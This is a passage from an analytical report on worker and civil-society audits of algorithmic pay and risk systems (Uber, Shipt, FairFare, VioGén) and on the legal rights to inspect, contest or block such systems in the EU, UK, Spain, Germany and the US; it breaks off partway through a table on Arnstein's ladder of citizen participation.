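The evidence that pay became harder to predict is weaker than it first appears. The researchers trained models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day. They scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023. The researchers conclude that drivers' knowledge of which trips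 paid well had lost much of its value. However, their model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Uber changed how it recorded fares in February 2022 and apparently changed it back a year later, so the −54 may partly reflect how fares were recorded rather than what drivers were paid. A model trained on trips from 2023 also predicted 2024 pay well, which suggests that drivers could learn the new pattern.

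The evidence on inequality is clearer. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. They did not differ clearly in experience or hours worked, though the drivers whose hourly earnings rose tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered. Drivers who joined after the change earned more than longer-serving ones, so the averages in the table understate the fall in longer-serving drivers' earnings.

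The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with a grievance may have been keener to join. The mix of men and women was close to that of the wider trade, but the sample was somewhat younger. The researchers had no similar city without dynamic pricing for comparison, and they say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. The audit is good evidence that these drivers' working conditions got worse, but weaker evidence of how much dynamic pricing contributed.

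Uber said it did not recognise the figures, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It said UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber received. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer, so the total does not refute the audit. The weekly breakdown restores some information drivers had lost, but it averages over trips, which hides the larger share Uber takes of expensive fares. Uber also subtracts passengers' discounts when calculating its share, which the audit did not.

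Uber introduced those weekly figures around the end of 2024, months before the audit came out, so the audit cannot have caused the change. Its influence since then has been on campaigns, with Worker Info Exchange using it to demand payment for all working time and a ban on dynamic pay. The group also estimated that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, but it relied on a worldwide rise in Uber's commission from 20 to 30 per cent, which is larger than the rise the audit found in the UK.

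In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a report for the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, Sharp uses the audit to argue for an end to dynamic pay and for collective rights over data, which would let unions pool workers' records without gathering them one request at a time. Sharp also notes that a tribunal ruled in January 2025 that drivers for another firm, Addison Lee, are working whenever they are logged in. The ruling supports the Uber drivers' definition of working time but does not require Uber to change its pay.

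### Shipt in the United States

Shipt, a grocery delivery company owned by the retailer Target, used to pay its workers $5 an order plus 7.5 per cent of the customer's bill, so a worker earned $8.75 before tips on a $50 order. During 2020 it moved workers to an undisclosed formula, which it said would match pay more closely to the effort an order required.

Workers who suspected a pay cut began sharing screenshots of their pay, and organisers copied the figures into a spreadsheet by hand. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the tool that replaced this work. Workers texted screenshots to a phone number, and software read the figures and could reply with their average pay and what the old formula would have paid them. The organisers preferred texting to a website because many workers had no desktop computer. They also talked one-to-one with workers about their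 concerns and brought those concerns to the meetings that settled the research questions.

By October 2020 the tool had collected 5,684 orders from 201 workers. The software sometimes misread screenshots, for example reading a $16 payment as $6. After removing inconsistent records and workers with fewer than ten orders, the researchers had 5,271 orders from 140 workers.

Because the old formula was public, they could calculate what it would have paid for each order and compare that with the actual payment. This comparison is stronger than the one the Uber drivers had, because a change in demand or in the workforce cannot explain a difference between two payments for the same order. The method does not show whether the new system also changed which orders a worker was offered.

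About 41 per cent of the workers earned less per order under Shipt's new formula, and half of those lost at least 10 per cent. Almost a third earned more, and pay changed little for the remaining quarter or so. The average worker gained $0.57 an order, which largely matched Shipt's statement that average base pay was consistent overall and slightly higher in some markets. But workers could not tell from that average whether their own pay had fallen.

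Calacci and Pentland also estimate that 35 per cent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. This figure is rougher because they measured a shift from the first delivery of the day to the last, including any breaks and any time spent working for other apps.

Shipt could reasonably object that any redistribution of pay leaves some workers earning less. Suppose there are two kinds of order, and the new formula pays $16 for each hour of work.

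| Order | Customer's bill | Time needed | Old pay | New pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large but quick | $200 | 45 minutes | $20 | $12 |
| Small but slow | $40 | 60 minutes | $8 | $16 |

The company pays $28 for the pair under either formula. But anyone who specialises in large, quick orders earns 40 per cent less under the new one, even though it does exactly what the company promised.

The workers' campaign responded to this objection in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers* (2020), published by Coworker.org, the non-profit organisation that supported the audit. It points out that the same people lost money week after week, whereas errors in estimating effort should have affected everyone. This is evidence against random error, but it does not answer the objection, because a worker who usually picks large, quick orders would also lose money every week.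 Shipt's explanation would hold if these workers' orders needed less effort, but if they needed just as much, something else was lowering their pay. To find out, the auditors would have needed to know how long each order took to shop for and how far the worker drove, and the screenshots did not contain enough detail.

Coworker.org also found a drop in pay that is harder to explain as redistribution. In the week of 7 October, after the new formula had reached everyone, more than 60 per cent of workers earned less than they would have under the old one. The average payment had also fallen by about 15 per cent since the full launch. Shipt may have used a generous formula during the transition and then made it less generous, but one week of data is too little to show that, and average payments could also have fallen because orders were smaller.

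Workers demanded a return to transparent pay and announced a three-day boycott from 17 October 2020, along with demonstrations at the headquarters of Shipt and Target. Two years later, Calacci and Pentland do not report any change to the formula in response. They also say that no workers' group had used the tool without researchers, because someone still had to analyse the data.

### FairFare and Colorado's pay-transparency law

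A Colorado labour union's bill to make ride-hailing companies more transparent failed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. *FairFare* (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers with a grant for community-led audits approached the union that summer. The union's members first wanted to investigate misleading bonus offers, but these vanish from the screen within 30 seconds, often while the worker is driving. An organiser suggested measuring Uber's share of each fare instead.

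The researchers had proposed a sign in each car asking passengers to scan a code and enter what they had paid. Drivers objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then close their accounts, so the team switched to Argyle, a commercial service that can retrieve a driver's past pay and the passenger's price once the driver logs in. The switch protected drivers from complaints, but they had to trust another company with their records. It also limited the audit to Uber, because Argyle's data for Lyft did not include passengers' prices.

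The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. The average passenger paid $24.71, of which the driver received $13.60 in base pay and $2.82 in tips, and Uber kept $7.44. Uber's share averaged 30 per cent, reaching about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022 before falling to about 24 per cent in 2024. These figures probably overstate Uber's share somewhat, because this audit, unlike the UK one, excluded rides on which Uber lost money.

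The audit also contradicted some of what drivers believed. In a survey, drivers estimated Uber's share of the fare at 55 per cent on average, but the actual figure for those drivers was 33 per cent. They thought 21 per cent would be fair. The researchers report that Uber took a larger share on airport trips, but this depends on the measure. The most common share was slightly higher for airport trips than for others, while the average was 29 per cent, just below the 30 per cent for all rides.

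Drivers' pay did not necessarily rise when Uber took a smaller share. The Denver newspaper Westword reports a finding that Colorado drivers' base pay fell from about $1.50 a mile in 2019 to around 50 cents by 2024, even though Uber's share was below its peak by then. A campaign only to reduce Uber's share could therefore succeed without raising drivers' income.

Colorado's governor signed the union's new bill, SB24-075, on 5 June 2024. The researchers' accounts of their part in it differ. *Building on Colorado's Success*, a post by the team at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, states that the team influenced both the negotiations and the wording. It credits research on drivers' forum comments and interviews, and does not mention FairFare. The later paper reports that two union officials told the researchers FairFare's data had helped them prepare for negotiations and draft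 the bill, but that the team could not trace any phrase in the law to the data. The officials had reasons to be generous about the data's role, because they hoped to keep working with the researchers, one of whom was a part-time organiser for the union.

Calacci and colleagues found that the audit's averages were of limited use in public. Organisers preferred extreme cases, such as rides on which Uber had kept 80 per cent or more, because these illustrated injustice better. When the data did not support drivers' estimates of Uber's share, organisers looked for other data that would. The audit probably helped the union argue with companies that had their own statistics, but it was one influence among several.

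The law requires companies to disclose pay but does not set it. According to the Colorado Division of Labor Standards and Statistics' *Interpretive Notice & Formal Opinion ("INFO") #23B* (2025), a company must show the pay and the estimated time and distance before a driver accepts a trip. Afterwards it must show what the passenger paid and what the driver received, in larger type than the rest of the screen. Passengers must see both amounts before they can tip. At least once a month, drivers must also get a summary of their pay and the time they spent waiting, driving to passengers and carrying them. UK drivers needed subject access requests and two years of research to assemble similar information.

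Since August 2026, companies have also had to report to the state twice a year on account closures, a sample of trips, and each driver's time, mileage and pay. This data could eventually solve the problem of relying on volunteers, because it covers every driver and not just those who join an audit.

Uber sued before the disclosure rules took effect, arguing that they violated the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It told Westword that the law would distract drivers and reinforce "inaccurate perceptions about how much of the fare Uber actually takes". FairFare's survey supports Uber's view that drivers overestimate its share, although showing them the real figures seems a good way to correct that. Bloomberg Law's *Uber Lawsuit Fails to Block Colorado Driver Pay Notice Law* (2025) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law on 31 January 2025. The judge found that Uber had weakened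 its case by waiting so long, according to Law360's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. Moss et al*. Uber dropped the suit that November after a settlement whose terms neither side disclosed in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Settles Challenge to Colorado Driver Pay Disclosure Law* (2025).

Supporters of the law hoped that transparency would lead to rules on pay, but so far it has not. On 12 May 2026 a committee of the Colorado Senate voted 6–3 against a bill that would have regulated drivers' share of each fare. TSS Colorado's *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety* reports that opponents cited research finding that Seattle drivers earned less after the city raised their pay rates, because demand fell while more drivers joined. By then the union's side had data on how each fare was divided, but the argument had moved to what would happen if the state intervened, which records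 of past fares could not settle.

### VioGén in Spain

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to coordinate the protection of women who report violence by a partner or former partner. A police officer records which of 35 risk indicators are present, such as the use of weapons or threats of suicide by the aggressor. The software adds up weighted points and assigns one of five risk levels, from "unappreciated", meaning no noticeable risk, to "extreme". The level determines what protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level but not lower it.

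Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, asked the ministry for information in 2018 and later offered a free, confidential audit. Officials welcomed the idea but did not act on it. In 2021 Eticas began an external audit with the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of women who have survived domestic violence. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that the ministry never released the data used to build and test the system. The auditors instead interviewed survivors, lawyers and support organisations, and analysed public records of 1,000 women killed by partners or former partners.

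Homicide records can show whether VioGén underestimated the danger to women who were later killed, but not how often it gave similar scores to women who survived, or whether police protection saved some of them. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that 80 per cent of the women interviewed described problems with the system and that only 35 per cent knew their own risk score, but the sample was small. Even a random sample of 30, for example, would put the share who knew their score anywhere from about 18 to 52 per cent. The interviews are still good evidence that the process failed some women, which studies of the score's accuracy would not have detected. Eticas notes that most of those studies came from researchers who had helped to build the system.

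The audit's best-known figure is that officers left the automatic score unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas argues that they were effectively delegating the decision to the software. But the figure comes from a 2014 publication, not the audit's interviews, and it does not show how often officers should have raised the score.

Eticas also objects that VioGén rates most women's risk as low. In 2021 it put 87 per cent of active cases in the bottom two levels, although every woman had felt threatened enough to go to the police. That does not prove the scores wrong, since a woman can be right to report abuse and still face less danger than others. The share of active cases rated medium or higher rose from 5.8 per cent in 2015 to 12.9 per cent in 2021, according to Eticas's own table, although Eticas describes the distribution as stable over the years. Because this rise came before the audit,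 later increases would not necessarily be a response to it.

A developer's published account describes how the risk levels were set. In the version it covers, a woman with 21.8 points was rated low risk and one with 21.9 was rated medium risk. The developers wanted to miss few dangerous cases and to place most of the serious ones above medium. They also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available for protecting them. A "low" score could therefore partly reflect a shortage of police officers, and a woman who saw only the word "low" could not know that.

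A practical defence of this approach is that, if the police cannot guard everyone, putting more women in the high-risk group could leave less protection for those in the greatest danger. But the developers could have estimated the danger separately from deciding how to allocate resources. Each woman would then know how much danger she faced, and the public could see how many women at each level of danger went without protection.

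The official response mainly concerned access to documents. In February 2023 the opposition People's Party urged the government to commission an external audit (Grupo Popular, *Ana Vázquez insta al Gobierno a realizar una auditoría externa*, 2023). That August, Spain's transparency authority, the Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno (2023), partly upheld a complaint by Eticas over VioGén documents it had requested from the ministry. In another case before the Consejo, the ministry argued that the law did not require it to publish the questionnaire or its instructions. A partial right to documents is much less than the independent oversight and role for affected women in the system's design that Eticas had asked for, though it could make the next audit easier.

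### From effects to aims

The audits found real effects, but each result can be explained without assuming that the deployer put its own interests first.

| Audit | Main effect | Another possible explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, UK | Lower hourly pay and longer waits | More drivers or weaker demand | Pay and waiting times in a similar market without the change |
| Shipt | Two in five workers paid less per order | The formula rewarded effort, as promised | Time and mileage for each order |
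| FairFare | Uber's share varied widely between rides | Discounts or differences in operating costs | A breakdown of each fee |
| VioGén | Most women placed at low levels | Many really did face less danger | Scores and later violence for all cases |

Uber's larger cut of expensive fares could be a way to increase its margin or to subsidise cheap trips. Subsidies would explain why Uber sometimes paid drivers more than the whole fare. The drivers' records do not include the options Uber rejected, so they are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

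In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. Binns and colleagues quote this as evidence of the direction of Uber's pricing. The statement shows that Uber intended to tailor offers to individual drivers, but not whether the "right price" was one that suited the driver or the lowest one the driver would accept. To find out, an auditor would need to see what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip.

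In Spain, by contrast, the auditors could identify part of the system's aim without the case data, because a developer had written down how police resources affected the thresholds. Interviews showed how women experienced the system but could not have revealed that rule.

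## Which legal rights let affected people look inside a system or stop it?

The Uber drivers and the Spanish auditors of VioGén could not finish their checks because the deployers held the records they needed. Affected people's legal rights to get such records, or to stop a system, vary by country and by type of system. Many of the laws cover only a person's own data. A few let someone outside management block a system before anyone uses it.

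| What the law gives | Main examples | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of one's own data | Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The person the data describe |
| An explanation of a decision | The same article; Article 22C of the UK GDPR | People subject to automated decisions |
| A view of the system | Public registers; the EU Digital Services Act; freedom-of-information laws | Anyone, or vetted researchers in the case of platforms |
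| A say before use | GDPR Article 35(9); the EU AI Act; US federal guidance | Mostly whoever the deployer decides to hear |
| Power to limit or block | German works councils; the EU Platform Work Directive; Oakland's surveillance ordinance; court rulings | Workers' representatives, city councillors and judges |

### Your own data, and an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets you demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about you and the purposes it uses them for. The organisation normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy. The right covers data the organisation produced itself, such as a score. Drivers used the UK version of this right to audit Uber. But each reply covers one person, and a stated purpose such as "credit assessment" doesn't reveal what quantity a system maximises. The right may also shrink in the EU. In November 2025 the European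 Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection, and a company could try to apply that to workers gathering evidence about pay.

Article 15 also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked for an explanation, the agency sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good and said it had given certain facts about her equal weight. An Austrian court found this inadequate, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again.

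The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The judges suggested that the agency could instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

Suppose the score adds a point for each year at her current address, and she falls two points short. If the agency tells her that two more years there would have got her the contract, she can check whether the agency has the right moving date and challenge the refusal if it doesn't. This kind of explanation is more useful for correcting a decision than for finding out the system's objective. It doesn't tell her why the address counts, or whether the operator set the pass mark to keep customers out of debt or to protect its margin.

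This right applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier ruling, on the German credit agency SCHUFA in 2023, the CJEU made the right harder for companies to avoid by holding that a score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if a welfare officer genuinely weighs a score against other evidence, the claimant may have no right to an explanation of the score.

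The UK has a similar gap. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has given people subject to significant, solely automated decisions the right to get information about the decision, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act that introduced these safeguards also relaxed an earlier rule allowing such decisions only on limited grounds. None of the safeguards applies when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. It is hard to judge from outside whether involvement is meaningful, as it was with the Spanish police officers who reportedly seldom changed VioGén's scores.

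*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that an older duty partly fills this gap for British public authorities. In *Tameside*, a 1970s case about grammar schools, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed for a decision. Huq would extend the duty to information about whether an AI system is suitable and reliable enough for the official to depend on. However, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The duty also gives people grounds to challenge a decision, but no direct right to see the system.

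Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a significant decision about them, even if a human made the final choice. The Act classifies many systems used in hiring, credit and welfare as high-risk. But the Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, which may exclude simple programs that follow fixed rules.

### Registers and researchers' access

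People can't use any of these rights if they don't know a system exists. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of their algorithms in 2020, and UK government departments publish records under a national standard. A register can alert a community to a system it had never heard of. The deployer writes the entry, though, and a short description seldom settles whose interests the system serves. (Amsterdam later disclosed far more than this about one welfare model.)

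Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to share internal data with researchers. Vetted researchers can apply for the data if they are studying systemic risks, such as harm to public health or elections. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. In principle, researchers could now ask for the kind of test results that Facebook's staff discussed in private when they considered changing how the feed treated reshares.

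A community needs a researcher to make such an application for it, and the researcher must belong to a research organisation and satisfy a national regulator. The platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Non-profit groups have a separate route to data that are already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data. Neither route gives access to a hospital's or welfare office's software.

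### BOSCO and the right to see source code

Freedom-of-information law can be more useful for software that a public body runs. The fullest test so far comes from Spain, where the government discounts the electricity bills of poorer households. It tightened the rules after a 2016 court ruling and made everyone register again by the end of 2018. Electricity suppliers approve or refuse applicants based on the result from BOSCO, a program owned by the ministry for ecological transition.

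Around the deadline, about 1.5 million beneficiaries had been approved, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*. An estimated 4.5 million people met the criteria. Some of the others had probably never heard of the discount or had given up on the paperwork, so the shortfall doesn't measure the software's mistakes. But more than half a million people had applied and been turned down.

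Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies, built an online tool with Spain's competition regulator to help people check whether they qualified. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that Civio then received dozens of calls from people who believed BOSCO had wrongly refused them. In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specifications, test results and source code, but got no reply. The Consejo, Spain's transparency authority, then granted access to some information about how the program worked. It withheld the code on the grounds that intellectual property law protected it, according to its summary *Source code of the telematic application of the social bond*.

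The design documents were enough to show that BOSCO was rejecting eligible people. For example, a widowed pensioner could qualify because of her status even if her income was above the limit for the means test. But if she had applied under the means test, BOSCO rejected her without checking whether her status qualified her. Civio reported the errors to the government and worked with officials to fix some of them. It still wanted the code to check for others.

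Civio went to court in June 2019 and lost twice. The first judge ruled that releasing the code would endanger public security and national defence, according to Civio's *Spanish court rejects opening code for automated public decisions* (2022). In April 2024 the National Court agreed that the code should stay secret. It relied on a government report that warned, among other things, that outsiders could use the code to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers or to reach tax records. Civio replied in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) that the code should not contain the passwords to those databases. The two courts ordered Civio to pay €3,500 in costs. By the time of the second ruling, the Consejo no longer opposed release.

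On 11 September 2025, in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over BOSCO's code. It held that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, and that officials must weigh any harm from disclosure against the public interest in each case. Several facts favoured Civio: the ministry owned the software, the code contained no personal data, and BOSCO was making decisions about vulnerable people without human involvement and without giving reasons. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) explains that the judges also thought publication could improve security, because outside experts might find weaknesses and officials would take more care. FSFE campaigns for free software and welcomed the ruling.

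Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, supports the principle but argues that the court made a basic factual mistake in assuming that the code was needed to detect BOSCO's errors. The rules for the discount leave no room for judgement, so an official could have found the errors by comparing each refusal with the application and the law. He thinks it was more serious that applicants got no reasons and that no official checked the refusals.

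He is right about any one applicant, and the errors Civio found without the code support him. But this method finds errors only in the files somebody checks. The code could reveal a rare mistake that affects a few hundred households, even if none of them has complained. Outsiders would need the code even more if a system had learned its rules from data, because they could not work out the correct answer from the law.

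The ruling may help less when a private company owns the software. The court suggested that officials could then allow access on conditions that prevent copying or disclosure. Similarly, according to AlgorithmWatch, German officials let one requester read the code of an auditing tool on a screen at the ministry.

Despite winning its case, Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year, and it made enforcement an aim for 2026. It had counted 1,266 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which Spanish public bodies failed to comply with transparency rulings. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests that would cite the judgment. Civio's targets included algorithms used in social security and public employment services.

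Spain's data protection authority has separately penalised the ministry over BOSCO. Tahirí Moreno reports that the ministry had not told applicants about the automated decisions, guaranteed them human intervention, or carried out an impact assessment.

### A right to be consulted

The missing assessment is where the GDPR gives affected people a say. Before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, an organisation must assess the purpose, necessity and dangers of the processing. Under Article 35(9), it must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", as long as this does not compromise commercial interests, public interests or security. European regulators' guidance says the organisation should record its reasons if it consults nobody or goes against the views it receives. But it does not have to follow those views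 or publish the assessment.

The AI Act also requires some organizations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use high-risk AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. They have to describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what could harm those groups, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then notify a regulator of the results. The binding text doesn't require them to consult anyone affected. A recital, which explains the law without creating duties, says only that they could involve representatives of affected groups where appropriate.

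A welfare office could therefore complete the whole assessment without speaking to any claimants. The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duty to do the assessment, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for systems of this kind until as late as December 2027. Claimants can't safely assume that the duty already applies to the office.

US federal policy briefly went further. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to consult affected communities, including underserved ones, about AI that affected people's rights or safety, and to use what they learned when making decisions. The memorandum that replaced this guidance in April 2025 still required feedback on "high-impact" AI from end users and the public, where appropriate, but no longer singled out affected communities. An agency's end users may be its own staff, like the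 clerks in the English hospital pilot. Neither memorandum gives the public a right to enforce in court.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a more permanent role for affected people. It is based on a programme at the Food and Drug Administration, the US medicines regulator, that recruits and trains patients to take part in overseeing drug companies. Patients contribute to decisions about how to design trials, what outcomes to measure, and whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. The memo proposes that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, involve trained representatives of affected people in purchases of AI for decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and bail. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would try the same when writing standards.

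The timing is the best feature of this proposal. If representatives help write the purchase requirements, they can object to a proxy such as cost before a supplier has built a system around it. They would also get training, which most people answering a consultation don't. But the comparison with medicines is limited, because the FDA can keep a drug off the market, while a purchasing agency can only decline to buy a system that a private employer or landlord could still use. Representatives who only give advice can also be overruled. The memo warns of "participation washing", in which organisations involve people for show.

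A second memo from the organisation, *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), urges US states to decide first whether to use AI at all. This is a useful addition because people who are asked only how to make a system fairer cannot reject its purpose.

### Power to limit or block a system

A works council can give German employees a chance to examine or stop a system that monitors them. Staff may elect one in any workplace with at least five permanent employees. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts read this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. A council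 can also ask a labour court to stop an employer that goes ahead without agreement. Since 2021 the law has treated outside expertise as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the employer usually pays for an expert.

The same section covers the principles used to set pay, unless a collective agreement already regulates them. Shipt's workers had to reconstruct a change to their pay formula from screenshots. If they had been employees of a German company with a works council, the company would probably have needed the council's agreement to make that change.

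However, the council has this power only over subjects the law lists. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The council also does not represent customers, patients or self-employed couriers, so it could agree to software that makes employees' work easier but treats customers worse.

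The EU Platform Work Directive covers platform workers, whom this kind of law often misses. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn it into national law. It requires platforms to tell workers the main factors in automated decisions and how much weight they carry. A human has to make any decision to suspend or close an account, and workers can demand a review of significant decisions. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country has to pay for an expert to help those representatives.

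These rules could supply much of what was missing from the Uber audit, though not in the UK, where the directive doesn't apply. They don't give workers a veto over pay formulas. The directive's rights to information and human review cover self-employed people, but its consultation rules mainly benefit employees. Workers in a country that missed the deadline will also struggle to enforce the directive against a private company, because it binds only the state until the country passes its own law.

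Some US cities give the final decision to elected politicians. A 2018 ordinance in Oakland, California, requires city departments to get the council's approval before they acquire or use surveillance technology. The department must publish a report on the technology's likely effects and a proposed policy for its use. A Privacy Advisory Commission of residents reviews both in public and makes a recommendation, and the council then decides whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Departments must report every year on how they used the technology, and people can sue over violations. In 2019 the council also banned the city from using facial recognition.

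The commission can therefore expose a weak case for a purchase, but it can't stop the purchase if the council wants it. The ordinance also covers only surveillance by the city, so the commission would not review a hospital's overbooking software, even if it affected more residents than a police camera.

Courts have stronger powers, but usually act only after a system is in use. The best-known case concerns the Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, which combined records on matters such as work, debts, housing and benefits to find people who might be committing welfare fraud. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes one of its warning signs, unusually low water use, which could mean that a claimant was secretly living with someone else or merely that the meter was broken. Officials had to investigate before penalising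 anyone, but they did not tell people that the system had flagged them, and people who found out could not learn why.

Civil rights groups sued in early 2018. On 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague ordered an immediate halt to SyRI, ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law was too opaque and had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion.

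SyRI had achieved little by then. Five municipalities had asked to use it, but only two of the projects went ahead, and the newspaper De Volkskrant found that the projects had detected no new fraud. After the ruling, two Dutch agencies re-examined their own fraud-detection systems. But the judgment concerned methods, so the government remained free to pursue the same aim with a different system. In April 2020 it introduced a data-sharing bill that opponents called "Super SyRI". It had responded similarly to a 2007 ruling against SyRI's forerunner, by passing the law that created SyRI.

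The court did not have to decide whether looking for fraud in poor neighbourhoods was a good use of public effort. Vervloesem cites estimates that welfare fraud costs the Netherlands €150 million a year and tax fraud €22 billion. This gap gives residents a reason to ask why SyRI was aimed at them, though it doesn't prove that the government chose the wrong target, because tax fraud may be harder to detect with such methods. Winning the case did not give residents a say in that choice.

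### Secrecy, gaming, privacy and cost

Deployers have reasonable grounds to keep some things confidential. A company that spent years developing a credit score could lose business if any customer could obtain the formula and pass it to a rival. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling struck down an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade secrets were at stake. It sensibly requires a company that objects to disclosure to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This protects real secrets, provided that the authority has enough skilled staff to check the company's claims. The case for confidentiality is much weaker for a public body that wrote its own software and sells nothing.

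The Dutch government also argued that fraudsters would change their behaviour if they knew SyRI's risk factors. How serious this danger is depends on the factor. Low water use was already a known warning sign, and hardly anyone would leave a tap running for months to make an empty home look occupied. A model that flagged claims submitted late at night would be easy to evade. Deployers also need to consider how secrecy harms honest people. Suppose a model flags 300 claimants, of whom 60 are committing fraud. If publishing its factors let 20 of those 60 escape, it would also let the 240 innocent claimants see which records to correct. A court or independent auditor could examine the most easily evaded factors in private. Disclosing how BOSCO worked would have given applicants almost nothing to exploit, because the conditions for the discount were already public.

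Privacy is a stronger objection to releasing case records than to releasing code. To verify the Austrian woman's score, a court-appointed expert wanted a list of other people's scores that the agency had calculated with the same rule over the surrounding year. The CJEU again let the authority or court see the data first and decide what to disclose. Organisers who want to pool records face the same privacy problem and have to protect their members' data as carefully as they expect the deployer to.

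Disclosure, consultation and negotiation with a works council all take staff time and can delay a useful system. A small clinic could reasonably object to preparing a full audit file for software that only prompts reminder calls. But affected people face costs when the law leaves enforcement to them. The electricity discount was worth about €85 a year to someone earning just under €940 a month. Civio's €3,500 in court costs would have paid for that person's discount for 41 years, so it made no sense for a refused applicant to fight the case alone. Sending a reason with every refusal would probably have been far cheaper for the ministry. The widowed pensioner could then have seen that BOSCO had considered only her income, and applied again on the basis of her pension.

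## How can real influence be told from token consultation?

Laws that entitle people to a hearing mostly leave the deployer free to ignore what they say. Token consultation means asking people for their views with no real possibility that the answers will change the decision. It is hard to recognise from outside because it can involve the same workshops, surveys and published summaries as consultation that does affect the decision. Workers and city residents argued about this difference decades before anyone applied it to AI.

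### Unions, planners and a ladder

In the 1970s, Scandinavian trade unions feared that employers would use computers to replace skilled workers or take the skill out of their jobs, so they began working with researchers to gain a say over the technology. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces participatory design to these projects. Designers had to learn how people did their work, and workers learned what the technology could do.

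The workers also had the support of their unions. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a "collective resource" approach, in which researchers shared technical knowledge so that unions could bargain with employers more effectively. If an employer ignored what workers said in a design session, the union could raise it again in negotiations. Large US companies, by contrast, adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products more quickly and cheaply. That aim did not require participants to benefit, and they were very unlikely to gain any power.

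In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, published a ladder for ranking how much power officials gave residents.

| Rung, from the top | Arnstein's category | What residents get |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control | Citizen power | They run the programme |
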